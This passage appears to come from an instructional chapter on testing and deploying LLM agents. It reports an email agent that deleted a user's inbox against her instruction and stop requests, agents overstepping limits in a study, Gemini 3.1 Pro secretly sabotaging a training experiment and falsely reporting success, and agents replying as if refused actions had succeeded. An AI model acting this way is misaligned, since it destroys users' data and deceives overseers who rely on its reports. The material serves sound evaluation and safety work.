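An agent can also fail because an instruction is no longer in its input. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model continues without it.

In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue was sorting email with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue describes asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and telling it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages over about three minutes telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director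 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction. If so, the earlier success was weak evidence that the instruction would work on the real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A developer can catch this problem by testing with inputs as large as the largest ones in deployment.

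Yue attributed the failure to compaction, but that explanation may be incomplete. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but told another user that she might have missed one. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after the new messages, although they may not have reached the model while it was working.

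The lost instruction was in a chat message, not the system prompt. Harnesses normally resend the system prompt in full after compaction, so the shop's escalation line would be safer there. But the summary could still omit facts from earlier in the run. If it left out that a claim had no receipt, the agent could follow the escalation line correctly and still pay the claim.

### Instructions as limits

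Yue stated the limit, but users often leave limits implied. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether agents respect these unstated limits. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Such actions were technically possible in the test environment, which contained no warnings against them, but every task could be completed without them.

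Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built each task around something that might tempt or mislead the agent, such as a vague request or a forged approval, so this figure doesn't estimate how often deployed agents overstep. The true rate on these tasks could be higher, because the judge looked only for actions the researchers had listed in advance.

Agents exceeded the task's limits in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed it, so a test that checks only the result would have passed all of those runs. The overall rate was about the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%), but higher effort seems to have lowered it by about 3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by about as much for Claude Sonnet 5.

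Agents overstepped more often when they met a harmless complication, such as an easy shortcut or a colleague's suggestion, than when they met a malicious instruction. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in this respect, the rates were 23.5% and 17.6% of runs. A developer who tests only against attacks would miss many of these failures.

Much of the overstepping also looks systematic. The researchers ran each agent (a combination of model, effort and harness) three times on 30 of the tasks, and 24.3% of the agent-task pairs had at least one overstep. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, that figure would be 47%. The rate for these 30 tasks may differ from 19.2%, but the gap suggests that the same agents tended to overstep on the same tasks each time.

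Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents may ask more often on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. In 68.4% of the runs where the agent both overstepped and asked something, it didn't ask until after the first overstep.

These results show that describing an agent's task only weakly limits what the agent will do. They don't measure how well agents obey limits stated outright in the system prompt. In the shop's case, "You handle refund claims" might not stop the agent from editing a customer's address, and a sentence forbidding such edits could well work better.

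### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If an agent is more careful when it detects signs of a test, its test results will make the prompt look safer than it will be after release.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports how often models voiced such a suspicion in simulated deployments. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has to run a training experiment that it objected to earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one run, it swapped a file so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported success.

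In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and each of the other models in at most 2. The model that most often secretly sabotaged the work was therefore also the one that most often mentioned a test. But the link was weak within Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These numbers are too small to show whether treating the situation as a possible test increased sabotage, reduced it or made no difference.

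The rates should also be read with caution. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one against only some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they didn't find a version that would make it fail. They also counted a model's suspicion that it was being tested only if the model wrote it down, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

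Evaluation awareness may make the refund shop's measured failure rate too low, because an agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual. It is less of a problem when the shop compares two wordings. If the agent is equally careful under both, much of the effect cancels out, unless one wording makes the test look more artificial. The shop can reduce the risk by testing on copies of real claims rather than invented ones with names like "Test Customer".

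### Releasing a change in stages

Because tests can't reproduce every condition of deployment, developers often release a change to a small share of users first. Suppose the shop sends a random 5% of its 10,000 daily claims to an agent with the new prompt and the rest to the old one. If p₁ is the failure rate under the old prompt and p₂ the rate under the new one, the number of claims needed under the new prompt is about

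$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_2(1-p_2) + p_1(1-p_1)/19}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 19 appears because the old prompt handles 19 times as many claims as the new one. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% takes about 290 claims, less than a day's worth. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 4,600, or just over nine days' worth. In that time the new prompt would cause about 46 extra mistakes, compared with more than 900 if the shop released it to everyone.

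Running both prompts at once would also have helped diagnose the Claude Code faults, where users' complaints stemmed from several changes made at different times. A randomly chosen group without the length limit would still have experienced the other faults, so a difference between the groups would have suggested that the limit was the cause.

The calculation assumes that the shop knows which claims the agent got wrong, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain. If employees can check only 100 of the trial claims a day, detecting the one-point rise would take 46 days instead of nine. The shop can use the record of tool calls to monitor the escalation rate across all claims, and would see a large shift within hours. Employees would still have to check whether the agent's behaviour had changed for the worse.

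### Limits enforced in code

Some limits don't need to depend on the model reading an instruction correctly. If Yue's agent had been allowed only to read email, it couldn't have deleted any, whatever happened to the instruction. The shop could program its payment tool to reject any claim over $200 without a receipt.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares enforcement to instructions. The agent manages a project over 44 user messages. It must carry out each step when asked, but only once and only after certain other steps are complete. A run succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes.

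All the agents received the rules in the system prompt. Some had only the conversation to work from, and others also saw an accurate checklist of finished steps. A third version received an explicit instruction with each message, for example that a step was already done. The fourth received the same instruction, and software also refused any action that broke the rules. The first two columns below give success rates for two models without step-by-step reasoning. The last two come from a smaller test in which another model reworded all the user's requests:

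| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B | Original requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 55% | 32% | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction with each message | 84% | 68% | 92% | 58% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 98% | 100% | 78% |

Enforcement worked as well with the smaller model as with the larger one because it didn't depend on the model following instructions. Reasoning narrowed the gap between enforcement and the conversation alone, with Qwen3-235B succeeding in 95% of runs with enforcement and 80% with only the conversation.

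Both of the strongest methods did worse when the requests were reworded. Before the enforcement software could apply a rule, it used a language model to work out which step the user meant. That model was right every time with the original requests and about 97.7% of the time with the reworded ones. This is about one misreading per 44-message run, and a single misreading can make the agent skip a step. Enforcement still did better than the alternatives on the reworded requests, but its results now depended on wording.

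Enforcement works best when records can show whether an action is allowed. On a test of airline customer service, software that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the policy. On another test, where the agent had to judge from free text whether an action was due, enforcing the software's judgement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 63% to 55% because it blocked many correct actions. The shop's records can show whether a claim has a receipt, but not whether a case is "unclear". If the shop used a language model to enforce that part of the rule, the second model's prompt would have the same problem as the first.

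The agent also needs a notice when the software refuses an action. In 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply read as if it had completed the action. Notifying the agent within the same turn eliminated these false replies. Without a notice, the shop's agent might promise a customer a refund that the payment tool had rejected.

### Human review of an agent that leans one way

Employees could also approve the agent's decisions on borderline claims. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* gives a reason to doubt that this would correct a consistent bias. In this randomised trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts each spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate the benefits of a farm advice programme and recommend whether to expand or end it.

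Along the way, they faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for one of the two, chosen by coin flip. The agent had to stay honest and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, and that effect of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. But the random leans taken together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

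Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the analysts might have resisted a clearly bad choice. The agent had also been instructed to argue for one side, which is a stronger influence than a slightly loaded phrase. The trial covered one task. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but the late registration probably doesn't explain an effect as large as 86% against 50%.

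People may also miss plainly dangerous actions. In the newsletter *The AI Architect*, mvidmar quotes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code's automated alternative to approval prompts caught 89%. Anthropic sells that alternative, but the result is consistent with its finding that users approve 97% of the requests they see. The approval rate alone would be weak evidence, since most requests are probably harmless.

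A consistent bias is especially hard to notice one case at a time, because each borderline decision looks reasonable. The shop could instead ask employees to decide a random sample of 400 borderline claims without seeing the agent's decisions. If the employees paid 45% of the claims and the agent paid 60%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, even if no single payment looked wrong.
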